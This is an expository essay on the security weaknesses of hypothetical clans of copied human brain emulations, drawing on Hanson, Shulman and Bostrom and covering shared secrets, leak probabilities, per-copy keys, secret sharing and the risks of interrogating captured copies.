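# Security weaknesses of copy clans: shared memories, shared psychology and trust among copies of one mind

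## What a copy clan is and what its members share

A copy clan is a group of minds that run as software and are all descended, by copying, from one human being. No such group exists. The idea comes from a small body of speculative work on what would happen if engineers could scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Because the model would be software, they could run many copies of it. Each member of a clan would know from its own mind how the others think, which might let them trust each other more than strangers can. They would also remember the same secrets and tend to give way under the same pressures, so an attacker who captured one member might gain leverage over all of them.

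### Emulations, templates and branch points

An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A faithful emulation therefore carries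 what its original remembered, including things the original never wrote down or told anyone.

The same paper finds meaningful progress in brain emulation only for small organisms, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, while emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

An emulation's whole state at any moment, including its memories, habits and half-finished thoughts, is data that an operator can save and run on another machine. A saved state from which an operator makes copies is called a template. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the longest treatment of a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". Hanson describes each copy as a new em with "exactly the same memories and mental habits" and its own experiences from then on. The moment when two copies stop sharing a history is their branch point, and the differences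 that build up afterwards are their divergence.

The branch point determines which memories copies share. In an invented example, an emulation named Anna chooses a passphrase in March. In April an operator saves her state as a template, and in May starts two copies from it. In June the first copy learns a bank account number. Someone who captures the second copy can obtain the passphrase, which is older than the branch point, but not the account number. Dispositions are harder to sort into shared and unshared. A fear that Anna acquired at age six is still present in both copies in June, and probably ten years later, although different work and company may change how strongly each feels it.

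How much of a copy's life comes before its branch point depends on how people use copies. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations are near a subjective age of fifty or more (subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, which passes faster on faster hardware). Most are also temporary, and many of their tasks last a subjective hour. A copy made for such a task typically shares about fifty years or more of experience with its clan and has only an hour of its own. Training also lengthens the shared past, since training one worker and then copying her costs less than training many. Copies that last longer can diverge more. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and he leaves open whether identity fades gradually or in jumps as copies grow apart.

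### Superorganisms and trading clans

Writers have described two rather different ways a clan might live. Both draw partly on Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, which analysed copied minds using labour economics.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The definition applies whatever their reasons. A member might think that survival of a close copy is survival enough, or might care about the cause more than about herself.

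Shulman's case for expecting superorganisms is mainly economic. An operator could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, start a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. It also means deleting enormous numbers of copies, and emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Education offers a larger gain. The operator could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of the hardware, even a modest advantage of this kind would let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

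Shulman argues that copies of one saved state would make a reliable army, bureaucracy and police force because they start with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions. An organisation could test that state exhaustively, put it through staged situations and observe the software directly. It could then copy the state billions of times to staff these institutions, replacing each copy before its values had time to drift.

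Hanson defines a clan as all the copies of one original human, whatever they feel about one another. In his chapter summaries, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". In Cerullo's *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, he speaks of the few hundred biggest. These clans borrow money, bear liability, negotiate over labour and act in politics as units, but their members still have separate careers and interests.

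Hanson disagrees with Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but "perhaps not by much", and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains. For example, a copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also sees drawbacks to keeping copies alike. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, a clan that allows only short-lived copies of one central version would innovate less, and finding and removing differences in values might be expensive.

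A clan may or may not be a superorganism, and the difference affects its security. A superorganism of Shulman's kind keeps divergence among its members close to zero, so nearly anything an attacker learns about one member is true of the rest. A clan of Hanson's kind has more variety, and the property rights between its members could also serve as security barriers. But its members have private interests, so an outsider can bribe them. Neither Shulman nor Hanson was writing about this trade-off, though Hanson does observe in the post that even copies with no wish to steal from each other would need property rights enforced against copies of *other* people, who might rob or enslave them.

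### Memories, psychology and machinery

It helps to keep apart the several things that copies have in common, because they fail in different ways.

The memories that copies share include shared secrets, which are pieces of information that protect something and that several copies know because they remember the same past. Examples are a passphrase, the location of a hidden account, and the answer to a question that only Anna could know. A copy either knows such a secret or doesn't, usually depending on when it branched off. The clan can make many shared secrets useless by changing what they unlock, for instance by setting a new passphrase. It has no comparable remedy for an old disgrace or a hidden love affair, where the harm comes from other people finding out.

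Copies also share a temperament, values and habits of reasoning, though these are harder to inventory. They therefore share the mind's psychological levers, which are the arguments, threats, temptations or situations that reliably move a particular person. A lever's strength varies with circumstances, so an attacker could at best make a good estimate of how another copy would react. The attacker may be able to form part of that estimate without capturing anyone. In Hanson's account, the leading clans know each other very well because they have dealt repeatedly with the same few hundred or thousand personalities. He expects people from less common clans to suffer discrimination partly because of this familiarity.

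Copies of one person would very likely run on the same machinery, meaning the emulation program, the operating system and the hardware. But so would copies of everybody else, so a flaw in the emulation program would expose people outside the clan too. Clan members would share machinery that outsiders don't only if the clan had its own equipment. Hanson lists clan-specific brain hardware as one of several variations on his main scenario, and "more difficult computer security" as another, which suggests that the main scenario assumes security is fairly manageable.

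Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) centre their analysis in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* on that assumption. They tie the risk of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security, which they describe in terms of property in CPU cycles, the elementary steps of work that a processor performs. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can essentially prevent others from using their cycles without permission, but it is more likely to destabilise human geopolitics if cycles are ultimately easy to steal.

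According to Eckersley and Sandberg, publishing the methods and code of emulation seems to make it safer if computers can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They point to some arguments that computers can be made secure, and tentatively favour open science and free software. They add that emulation would have a more gradual impact if it arrived sooner, on slower processors, and suggest with less confidence that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

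Whether attackers or defenders generally win in computer security matters to a clan as well as to world politics. Theft of a company's computer time costs the company money, but an attacker who controls the processor running an emulation can pause her, copy her, or restart her in a setting of the attacker's choosing. If attackers generally win, careful handling of passwords will not help a clan much, because the attacker can take the mind that remembers them. If defenders generally win, the remaining danger comes from the occasional badly guarded copy, so it matters a great deal how much that copy can give away.

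### The argument in four premises

The case that clans are insecure can be laid out as follows.

1. Copies hold the same secrets and dispositions.
2. An attacker can capture at least one copy.
3. What the attacker learns from that copy works on the others.
4. The clan cannot change what its members share fast enough to prevent the damage.

If all four hold, the clan is about as secure as its least protected member. Protecting the treasurer well does little good if a courier on a rented machine remembers the same passphrase and has the same weaknesses.

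Shulman and Hanson both assume that copies start out the same, which is nearly true by definition at the moment of copying. Shulman presents this sameness almost entirely as an advantage and does not discuss the passwords or psychological weaknesses that copies would share. He comes closest to the problem in a passage on treaties. He suggests that two powers that distrust each other could admit joint teams of inspectors to their territory if the inspectors regularly reverted to an earlier saved state, because what they had learned could not then be used to attack the host. He clearly saw that a copy's memories can be dangerous, in this case to the country under inspection.

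Hanson makes the most direct statement about capture. He writes in his chapter summaries that some emulations would let anyone copy and run them, but that most would fear mind theft as a route to "torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". Of these, exposed secrets matter most here. He adds that many strategies exist for avoiding mind theft, so he does not treat capture as inevitable.

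However, a larger clan is more likely to have at least one copy captured. If each of *n* copies runs an independent risk *p* of capture in a year, the chance of at least one capture is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a million per copy, that chance is about 1 per cent for a clan of ten thousand, about 63 per cent for a clan of a million, and nearly 100 per cent for a clan of ten million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows *p* and real risks would not be independent. Where copies share machinery, one flaw may expose many of them at once. For a given *p*, this makes both a year with no captures and a year with a mass capture more likely than they would be if the risks were independent. Saved states are also targets. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Over a twelve-hour working day, that would produce at least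 144 copies of the same memories, each of which somebody would have to guard or destroy.

Shulman and Hanson differ somewhat on how strong the motive for theft would be. Shulman expects an unprecedented incentive for piracy, because emulation labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any software does today. Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. This disagreement matters less for a clan's security, because a thief who wants the clan's money or plans values a stolen copy for what she knows, whatever her wage.

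The premise that lessons transfer from one copy to another has indirect support. Shulman's proposals for training and for testing loyalty both depend on it, since exhaustively testing a saved state before copying it would be pointless if the results did not hold for the copies. He expects some of the useful discoveries to be specific to the idiosyncrasies of the emulation under study, which would make them valuable only within its clan. An attacker with a stolen copy and enough hardware could run the same experiments for malicious purposes. Hanson's scenario also includes a benign use, in which clans coach their members with statistics drawn from similar copies. He adds that teams may create unique cultures that make such advice less useful, a limit that applies equally to an attacker. Lessons should therefore transfer well soon after a branch point and less well later, at a rate nobody has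 measured.

A clan whose weaknesses become known can in principle change its passwords, but it might struggle to change its members' shared personality in time. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Shulman is more hopeful about altering minds by mass experiment, but he expects most alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. On either view, a clan that discovers an enemy knows its psychological weak points will not be able to remove them quickly. Warning its members would be much quicker than altering them, but how well a warning protects people against manipulation is an empirical question that neither Hanson nor Shulman addresses.

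In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed treating each family of copies as a single citizen with guaranteed votes and income. Another replied that the less efficient families would have to defend their resources against the more efficient ones, and that the attacks might be military, political, "algorithmic (information security)" or "memetic", meaning through ideas. The last two roughly correspond to attacks through shared secrets and shared psychology. The second participant was worried about competition between families, though, and did not ask whether being copies made a family easier to attack.

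A secret is only as safe as the least protected member who holds it. A copy of Anna made in February cannot betray a passphrase chosen in March, however carelessly someone guards her. Members also include saved states that nobody is running. An archive from April contains the passphrase just as a running copy does, and because it is inactive, a thief can duplicate it without any member of the clan noticing.

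## Passwords and secrets that every copy remembers

Copies inherit the secrets from before their branch point, and they may come to share others later if each learns them separately or one tells the other. A copy made in July from another copy inherits everything the older copy had learned by then, including what it learned after the older copy's own branch point.

The two Annas started in May are Anna.1 and Anna.2. If Anna.1 learns the bank account number in June and an operator copies her in July, the new copy is Anna.1.1. A thief who captures Anna.1.1 gets the number, even though that copy did not exist when Anna.1 learned it. The numbering scheme comes from *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), a piece of fiction written as a user manual for an emulation who lets anyone download and run him. Its narrator, LoadBear.1.1.3.15, is the fifteenth copy started from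 LoadBear.1.1.3, which is the third copy started from LoadBear.1.1, and so on back to the original scan.

Such names record descent but not dates. To work out what a captured member could reveal, a clan would also need to know when each branch occurred and what each member had learned by then. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history, which would provide some of this information.

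Emulations of people would forget as people do, so some copies may lose a secret they once shared. In ten years, Anna.1 may no longer remember the passphrase from March that Anna.2 still types every day. This gives the clan limited protection, because a thief with the April archive can question a mind that learned the passphrase only a month earlier. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help the law establish what someone knew and intended, which gives people a reason to keep old archives.

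Copies made for an hour's work therefore hold nearly all the same secrets. Copies that have lived apart for years share their old secrets but few of their recent ones. How much this matters depends on the kind of secret.

### Replaceable, irreplaceable and predictable secrets

The clan can replace passwords, cryptographic keys and hiding places. To replace one in time, it has to know that the secret leaked and remember everything it protected, which is harder if Anna used one passphrase in several places.

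A mind's biography is irreplaceable, and institutions sometimes make matters worse by using biographical facts as passwords, for instance by asking for the name of a first pet. Every Anna can answer that question, and so can anyone who has captured an Anna. Hanson expects children to be rare among emulations and often to be like celebrities, because many future copies will know the details of their lives. (Whether shared memories can still help a clan to recognise its members is a separate matter.)

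Some irreplaceable secrets belong to other people. If a friend told Anna in confidence about an illness, and Anna later became the template for a thousand workers, all of them know about it. The friend agreed to tell only Anna, may never learn how many copies there are, and has no say in how well their owners guard them.

An attacker who has captured one copy may be able to predict secrets that the others have not yet chosen. Suppose the clan discovers the capture and tells every member to choose a new passphrase. The attacker can ask the captured copy to choose one too, record her answer, restart her from the same saved state and ask again in slightly different circumstances. If she chooses the same phrase in 200 runs out of 1,000, the attacker has roughly a one-in-five chance of guessing the passphrase of another copy in a similar situation at the first attempt. More generally, if the mind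 chooses its favourite candidate with probability *q*₁, its next favourite with probability *q*₂ and so on, an attacker allowed *k* guesses succeeds with probability *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ. Limits on failed attempts keep *k* small, and divergence between copies makes the attacker's estimates less accurate. Nobody knows what the probabilities would be for an emulation.

Two copies could be extremely similar immediately after copying. If they run the same program and receive the same inputs, they go through the same mental states, except for differences caused by hardware errors or randomness in the emulation. If both were asked to think of a random word, they would think of the same one.

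Having a machine choose keys and passwords at random is an easy way to make them hard to guess. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing Anna's mind does not help anyone guess it. This helps less with choices that a copy has to make alone and in a hurry, such as where to hide or what code word to improvise.

### How the chance of a leak grows

The formula for the chance of at least one capture also gives the chance that a secret leaks. Here *p* is the probability that, within a year, an attacker captures a particular holder and obtains the secret from her, and *n* is the number of holders. If their risks are independent, all of them keep the secret safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

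P(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 copies (*n*) independently has a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of leaking the secret, the probability that they all keep it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one copy leaks it is therefore about 63 per cent.

If a secret is recent, far fewer copies may know it than the clan has members. The holders may also outnumber the running copies, because saved states can contain the secret too. In LoadBear's story, 2,387 copies are running, while estimates put the stored copies of the original mind at around 15,000.

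When *np* is well below one, the chance of a leak is close to *np*, so a clan can reduce it by guarding each holder better or by having fewer holders. To bring the 63 per cent down to 1 per cent with a thousand holders, the clan would have to cut each copy's risk to about one in 100,000. It would get the same result by leaving each copy's risk at 0.1 per cent and telling only ten copies. Telling fewer copies is likely to be much easier, but it works only for secrets that arise after the copies have branched.

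Holders rarely face equal risks. If holder *i* has risk *pᵢ*, the chance of a leak is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Suppose 999 copies in a well-guarded building each have a risk of one in a million, and one courier on a rented machine has a risk of 5 per cent. The 999 together contribute about 0.1 per cent. The courier brings the total to 5.1 per cent, so almost all the danger comes from her, and spending more on the building would barely reduce it.

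A captured human may refuse to talk, which would make *p* smaller than the chance of capture. An emulation's refusal probably protects less, because her captor can restart her after each failed attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. Hanson also thinks that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would presumably be easiest between copies of one person, though it would reveal only what the captive was thinking about at the time. It seems prudent to assume that a captor will learn any secret the captive remembers.

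### A separate key for each copy

The obvious way to reduce the number of holders of each secret is to give every copy her own key. Public key cryptography suits this purpose, and Hanson lists its wider use among the likely practices of an emulation society. Each party signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A bank that knows Anna.2's public key can verify her orders without holding anything that would let a thief forge them.

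A separate hardware device generates a copy's key pair from fresh randomness only after an operator has made the copy. The clan then enters the public key in a register under her name, with a note of what she may do. When she wants to move money, she asks the device to sign the order. The device never shows her the private key, so she cannot remember it, and nobody can get it by questioning her, copying her or stealing her saved state.

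If the operator generates a key before branching, every copy starts with it. Copies can also end up with the same key if the software that the operator saves and duplicates contains the key or the random number generator. Engineers already face this hazard with virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Two virtual machines restarted from the same snapshot may produce identical "random" keys unless they receive new randomness.

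The arrangement also relies on the device being harder to break into than the copy. If attackers generally win in computer security, as in the worse of the two cases Eckersley and Sandberg describe, they may take the keys from the device itself.

Separate keys can fail together if they have a common source. Intel's HDCP system encrypts video between a player and a screen. Its licensing body gave each device its own set of forty secret numbers and could revoke any device whose numbers leaked. But it computed all the sets from one master key, a table of forty rows and forty columns. Each device's numbers were simple sums of entries in that table, so anyone with the numbers from about forty suitable devices could work out the table by solving simultaneous equations. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001. In September 2010 someone published the master key online, and Intel confirmed within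 days that it worked. Anyone could then produce valid keys for any number of imaginary devices, so revoking individual devices no longer achieved much. A newer version of the standard used a different design, but equipment already sold kept the old one.

A clan would repeat HDCP's mistake if each Anna made her key by combining a passphrase from before the branch point with her own serial number. Any one Anna could then compute all the others' keys, even though the keys would look unrelated. This would be worse than HDCP, where an attacker needed about forty devices.

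If the copies have truly separate keys, the clan only has to remove the captured copy's public key from the register. Everyone who relies on the register then stops accepting her signatures, and the other 999 copies keep working. If all the copies shared one key, revoking it would lock out the whole clan until somebody distributed a new one.

But revoking a key does nothing until the clan notices the capture and everyone who accepts the key has heard about it. In Hanson's scenario, emulations typically run at about a thousand times human speed. If the captor runs his captive that fast, an hour's delay gives her about six subjective weeks to plan or negotiate for him. The bank's own speed may limit how much he can take.

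Many copies must share some secrets, such as the code for a shared building. The clan can change these on a schedule without waiting for evidence of a leak. If each of a thousand holders has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of leaking the code, a code that lasts one month has about an 8 per cent chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak over the year is still 63 per cent, but a thief can use what he learns for a month at most. This protection fails if he still controls a captured copy when the clan sends her the next code.

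### Repairing a compromised channel

Copies also need to talk privately, and a captured copy's equipment may hold the keys that encrypt her messages. An eavesdropper with those keys might be able to read messages it has already recorded and the clan's future ones.

In the talk *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, Garratt compares what an attacker must do under different designs. Against some older protocols, an attacker can record encrypted traffic, steal a long-term key years later and then read everything. Forward secrecy prevents this, so the attacker must steal the key first, wait for a conversation that interests him and place himself between the two parties while it happens. Under post-compromise security, he must attack immediately after stealing the keys and keep attacking, or he loses access to later conversations.

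Forward secrecy commonly relies on Diffie–Hellman exchange. Anna.1 picks a random number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, where *g* is a public value in a suitable mathematical group. Anna.2 picks a random *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both can now compute *g*ˣʸ, which they use as the key for this conversation. An eavesdropper who has seen only *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ has no practical way to compute it. The copies use their long-term keys only to sign the exchange, which shows who sent what. Once both have deleted *x*, *y* and the conversation key, a thief who steals the long-term keys still cannot decrypt a recording of the conversation.

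Protecting future messages is harder. In *On post-compromise security*, Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016) gave the first formal definitions of security when an attacker already has one party's secrets. They showed that useful guarantees are achievable under two threat models, even though someone who has all of Anna.2's secrets can do whatever she can.

In one model, the attacker can use the long-term key for a while but never learns it, as when he briefly controls a copy and her signing device. A well-designed protocol can restore security once he loses the device, but the simple exchange above does not. While he has the device, he can pick his own number *z*, have the device sign *g*ᶻ, and keep the signed message to impersonate Anna.2 months later. The usual fix is for the other party to send a fresh random number each time and require the signature to cover it, so that a signature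 prepared in advance will not pass.

In the other model, the attacker has learned the long-term key itself. The two parties can still recover if they keep a secret that changes with every exchange and require it in the next one. After one exchange that the attacker neither controlled nor interfered with, both hold a value he lacks. A protocol that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next cannot achieve this. In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues describe the result as a limit on how many messages a breach exposes before the channel is secure again, and propose a taxonomy of such protocols.

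This is well suited to countering one kind of theft from a clan. If a thief secretly copies Anna.2's saved state, including her keys, while the real Anna.2 keeps working, the duplicate's keys may stop working after the real Anna.2 exchanges a few more messages with Anna.1. It does not help if the thief holds the only running Anna.2 and answers her messages himself.

An operator who rolls Anna.2 back to last week's archive may also restore last week's channel secrets. Anna.1 has since moved on to newer secrets, so she can't tell the restored Anna.2 from a thief with an old copy. The clan would need another way to readmit Anna.2, and attackers would then target it. Keeping channel secrets out of the archives and giving every restored copy new keys would avoid part of the problem. Archiving old channel secrets also undoes forward secrecy, which requires both parties to delete them.

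Garratt lists several limits of the Signal analysis that also matter for clans. It was theoretical and did not examine actual software, it assumed that keys were distributed honestly, and it had not yet considered people with more than one device. A clan has the multiple-device problem in an extreme form.

### Splitting a secret among several copies

Some replaceable secrets, such as the key to the clan's archives, are too important to entrust to any single copy but must survive the loss of several copies. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can be used to recover it, but fewer than *k* give no information about it.

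The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. A scheme that requires three shares uses a curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random. In a small example, the secret is 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are then 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6, and each of five copies receives one value and its *x*. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by computing 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, which leaves 7 after division by 11. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets exactly one curve passes through their two points. Real systems use the same arithmetic with much larger numbers.

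Suppose five copies each face a 10 per cent chance of capture. If all five know the secret, it leaks with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If each copy instead holds one of five shares and recovering the secret takes three, the attacker has to capture at least three copies. The probability of exactly three captures is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 per cent, of exactly four 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045 per cent, and of all five 0.001 per cent. The total is about 0.86 per cent, so splitting the secret makes a leak nearly fifty times less likely. This again assumes that captures are independent, and also that an attacker who captures one copy cannot use her to obtain the shares of two others, for instance by trickery.

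Requiring all five shares would reduce the leak probability to 0.001 per cent, but losing any one share would then destroy the secret. If each share also had a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the clan would have a 41 per cent chance of losing the secret. Under the three-of-five rule, it would lose the secret only if at least three shares were lost, which again has a probability of 0.86 per cent.

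Copying weakens secret sharing in two ways. If an operator gives Anna.1 a share and then copies her, Anna.1.1 has that share too. An attacker still needs three shares but has more places to look for one of them. And if a copy devises the secret herself and then splits it, she remembers all of it, as will everyone later copied from her. It is better for a machine to generate the secret and distribute the shares without any copy seeing it. Even then, the computer that combines the shares briefly holds the whole secret each time it is used.

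Players of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, in which companies store people's minds as backups, reached similar designs in *Brainwashing virii*, a forum thread started by Otaku Mike. One player proposes encrypting each stored mind and splitting the key into five parts, any three of which unlock it. He adds that a very cautious company might split the mind file itself, so that a thief would have to steal from three locations. He notes that this could still go wrong if the company is dishonest, if someone has tampered with its hardware, or if the customer let malicious software into her own system before making the backup. Threshold sharing could make stored copies much safer, but it doesn't protect a mind once someone decrypts it to run it.

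### Secrets that nobody can reissue

Good key management protects a clan's power to spend money, sign contracts, open archives and read messages. A captured copy who has no keys in her head can give away little of that power, and the clan can soon revoke whatever access her device allowed. LoadBear's story is an extreme case. Before his death he devised protocols for his copies to recognise each other, including what he called a "time travel password". He then published his mind, so anyone willing to investigate could find the password. But his copies use software that manages encryption and signature keys, and keys created after branching could in principle stay secret even though everything before branching is public.

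Forward secrecy deletes the key to a conversation but not the copies' memory of it. If Anna.1 and Anna.2 discuss a scandal over a perfectly secure channel, anyone who captures either of them can still ask her what they said.

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The stolen data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, by the agency's revised estimate. The agency could offer victims identity monitoring but not new fingerprints. Applicants for security clearances had also answered questions about their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts, and those answers will be useful to a blackmailer for as long as they remain true and embarrassing. Every copy in a clan would carry the equivalent of these records in memory.

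Emulations have one defence that humans lack: they can end the copy that knows a secret. Hanson calls copies made for a single working day or less "spurs", and suggests using them for counselling, auditing and law enforcement, where privacy matters. He also describes a "safe", a sealed computer that can output only a single yes or no. Anna and a business partner could each put a spur inside. Anna's spur would reveal her secret, the partner's spur would judge whether it justified her request, and both would end after giving the answer. Hanson sees this as a way to show someone that they would agree with you if you could tell them what you know. Rollback, as with Shulman's treaty inspectors, works on the same principle. In each case, the protection depends on nobody having saved the copy that knows the secret.

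These methods keep new secrets from spreading. To keep an old secret from future copies, the clan could make them from a template saved before the mind learned it. Those copies would lack every skill and memory acquired since, and existing copies would still know the secret. No such template exists for secrets from Anna's childhood, because she was already an adult when engineers scanned her brain.

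## How a captured copy could be used to manipulate the others

Separate keys and short-lived codes limit the secrets a thief can get from a captured copy of Anna, but he can still study her psychology. Because she is software, he can search by experiment for an argument, threat or bribe that moves her. If he finds one, he can try it on the other copies.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that exact copies would allow experiments "to identify psychological vulnerabilities and to perfect attacks" for use on a whole copy clan. The paper is a list of tentative claims about a future that humans share with digital minds, and this idea takes up a single sentence. They do not estimate how often an attack that worked on one copy would work on another, though much of the danger depends on that rate.

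### What a thief could do with a stolen mind

Unlike an ordinary kidnapping, duplicating Anna.2's saved state leaves no one missing, so Anna.2 may never learn that a thief is questioning another Anna. Bostrom and Shulman think that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a mind. They add that much of a state's wealth might lie in the intellectual property its digital minds embody, and that a single act of piracy could destroy that wealth. A thief may therefore take a copy for her skills and only later become interested in her weaknesses.

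The simplest way to use a captured copy is to extract her secrets, such as passphrases. These can be used against the other copies even if their characters have changed, because a passphrase works for anyone who types it.

He might also coerce her, by threatening pain, deletion or years of solitude, into working for him or writing to the other Annas in her own style. Bostrom and Shulman point out that personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, and that the law might have to direct its sanctions at the group's goals instead. A captor holding such a copy could likewise threaten her cause. He could also hold her hostage. Free Annas might pay a great deal to end her suffering if they regard her as themselves, but perhaps nothing if they regard her as a stranger with a familiar past. Hanson expects mind theft to inspire great moral outrage and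 charity efforts, which could raise money for ransoms as well as for catching thieves.

The captor could also send the captured copy back to her clan as his agent. He may not be able to edit her into a traitor if, as Hanson assumes, only a limited set of tweaks to an emulation is possible. It looks more practical to restart a thousand copies of her, try to persuade each one, and send back only the most convinced. He would still have to substitute that copy for a genuine member without the clan noticing.

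A captor may also study a captured copy to find approaches that will persuade the free copies, or to predict how much the clan will concede in a negotiation. Both uses depend on the free copies reacting as the captive does.

### Interrogation from a saved state

If a captor restores an emulation to an earlier saved state after each failed interrogation, he remembers every attempt and she remembers none of them. A human prisoner would notice which subjects the interrogator kept returning to, and after catching him in one bluff she would be less likely to believe the next. The emulation can't learn from earlier attempts in this way. If she begins to trust her captor after two hours, he can save her at that point and start later attempts from there.

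Suppose each approach a captor tries on a copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of working. If he tries 1,000 and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, and on average five will. A free person who hears three such approaches has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of giving in. The captor would also need little time, since at a thousand times human speed, a thousand attempts of one subjective hour each, run one after another, take an hour.

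Assuming that the approaches are independent overstates the captor's chance of success. A thousand ways of offering Anna money are mostly the same approach, and if she can't be bribed, they will all fail. If only twenty approaches on his list really differ, his chance falls to about 10 per cent.

The attacker also has to work out which successes exploited a real weakness and which were accidents. Suppose one approach in a thousand exploits a real weakness and works on this mind nine times out of ten, while the others work only by accident, about 0.41 per cent of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5 per cent, but only 18 per cent of first successes would come from real weaknesses (0.001 × 0.9 divided by 0.005). The rest would depend on mood or timing and be useless against the other copies.

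A captor with a saved state of the copy can tell whether a tactic works reliably or succeeded by chance by restoring the copy and repeating the tactic ten times under slightly different conditions. A reliable tactic would almost certainly work at least five times, while one that had succeeded by chance almost never would. Interrogators of humans can't run this test, because the first attempt changes the person. Restoring the captive may therefore be more useful for checking tactics than for finding them.

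### From the captive to a free copy

Let *t* be the probability that an approach that worked on the captive also works on a free copy. A captor who tries a thousand approaches on the captive and then uses a successful one on a single free Anna succeeds with a probability of about 0.99 × *t*. She is nearly certain to give way if *t* is 1, and gives way about half the time if *t* is one half. If *t* is only 0.5 per cent, stealing the copy gains him nothing, because an untested approach would be just as likely to work.

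The same person does not always make the same choice twice. In an experiment that the economists John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, people chose between pairs of gambles and faced the same pairs again some days later. They chose differently about a quarter of the time. Many of those choices were close, so strong levers should work more consistently than this. Still, the result suggests that *t* could be well below 1 even for a copy that has hardly diverged.

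In one fictional example, some of LoadBear's copies faced certain deletion with time to spare and no way to get a message out. Some stimulated their pleasure centres until the end, while others put on their favourite music and scenery and tried to die with dignity. All came from the same template, and nobody in the story knows why they reacted differently. Small differences in circumstances could plausibly produce such different reactions, and a captor who saw only a few cases might conclude that the reaction he saw was the only one.

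As the copies diverge, *t* should fall further, probably faster for some levers than for others. An appeal to Anna's guilt about her brother may keep working for decades, but a promise to rescue her from a job she hates works only on copies who have that job. Hanson thinks minds become less flexible with experience, and most of his emulations are subjectively fifty or older, so their deep habits might change slowly even while their circumstances change quickly.

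Copies can also have the same motives but opposed interests. Bostrom and Shulman discuss AIs with "non-indexical" goals, which don't refer to whoever holds them. Copying such an AI produces a population with identical motives and a large body of data for predicting its members' behavior. Most people also have indexical goals. Anna.1 and Anna.2 each want to keep their own job, for example. A bribe that works on one might work on the other, but the captor would have to make sure it benefits the copy being bribed.

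The captive's reactions can mislead the captor because she is frightened and isolated, and he controls everything she hears. A free Anna can sleep on a proposal or call a friend. If she refuses, he can't restore her to an earlier state and try again, and she may warn the others. He gets thousands of attempts on the captive but perhaps only one or two on the free copies, who matter more to him. To use those well, he would want to rehearse under conditions that resemble a free copy's life.

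### Captives who cannot tell where they are

An emulation sees and hears whatever its computer supplies. In Hanson's scenario, emulations agree to be placed occasionally in "sims", simulated situations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. An emulation in an unusual situation therefore suspects that it is in a sim, and Hanson infers that this makes it especially loyal and reliable there.

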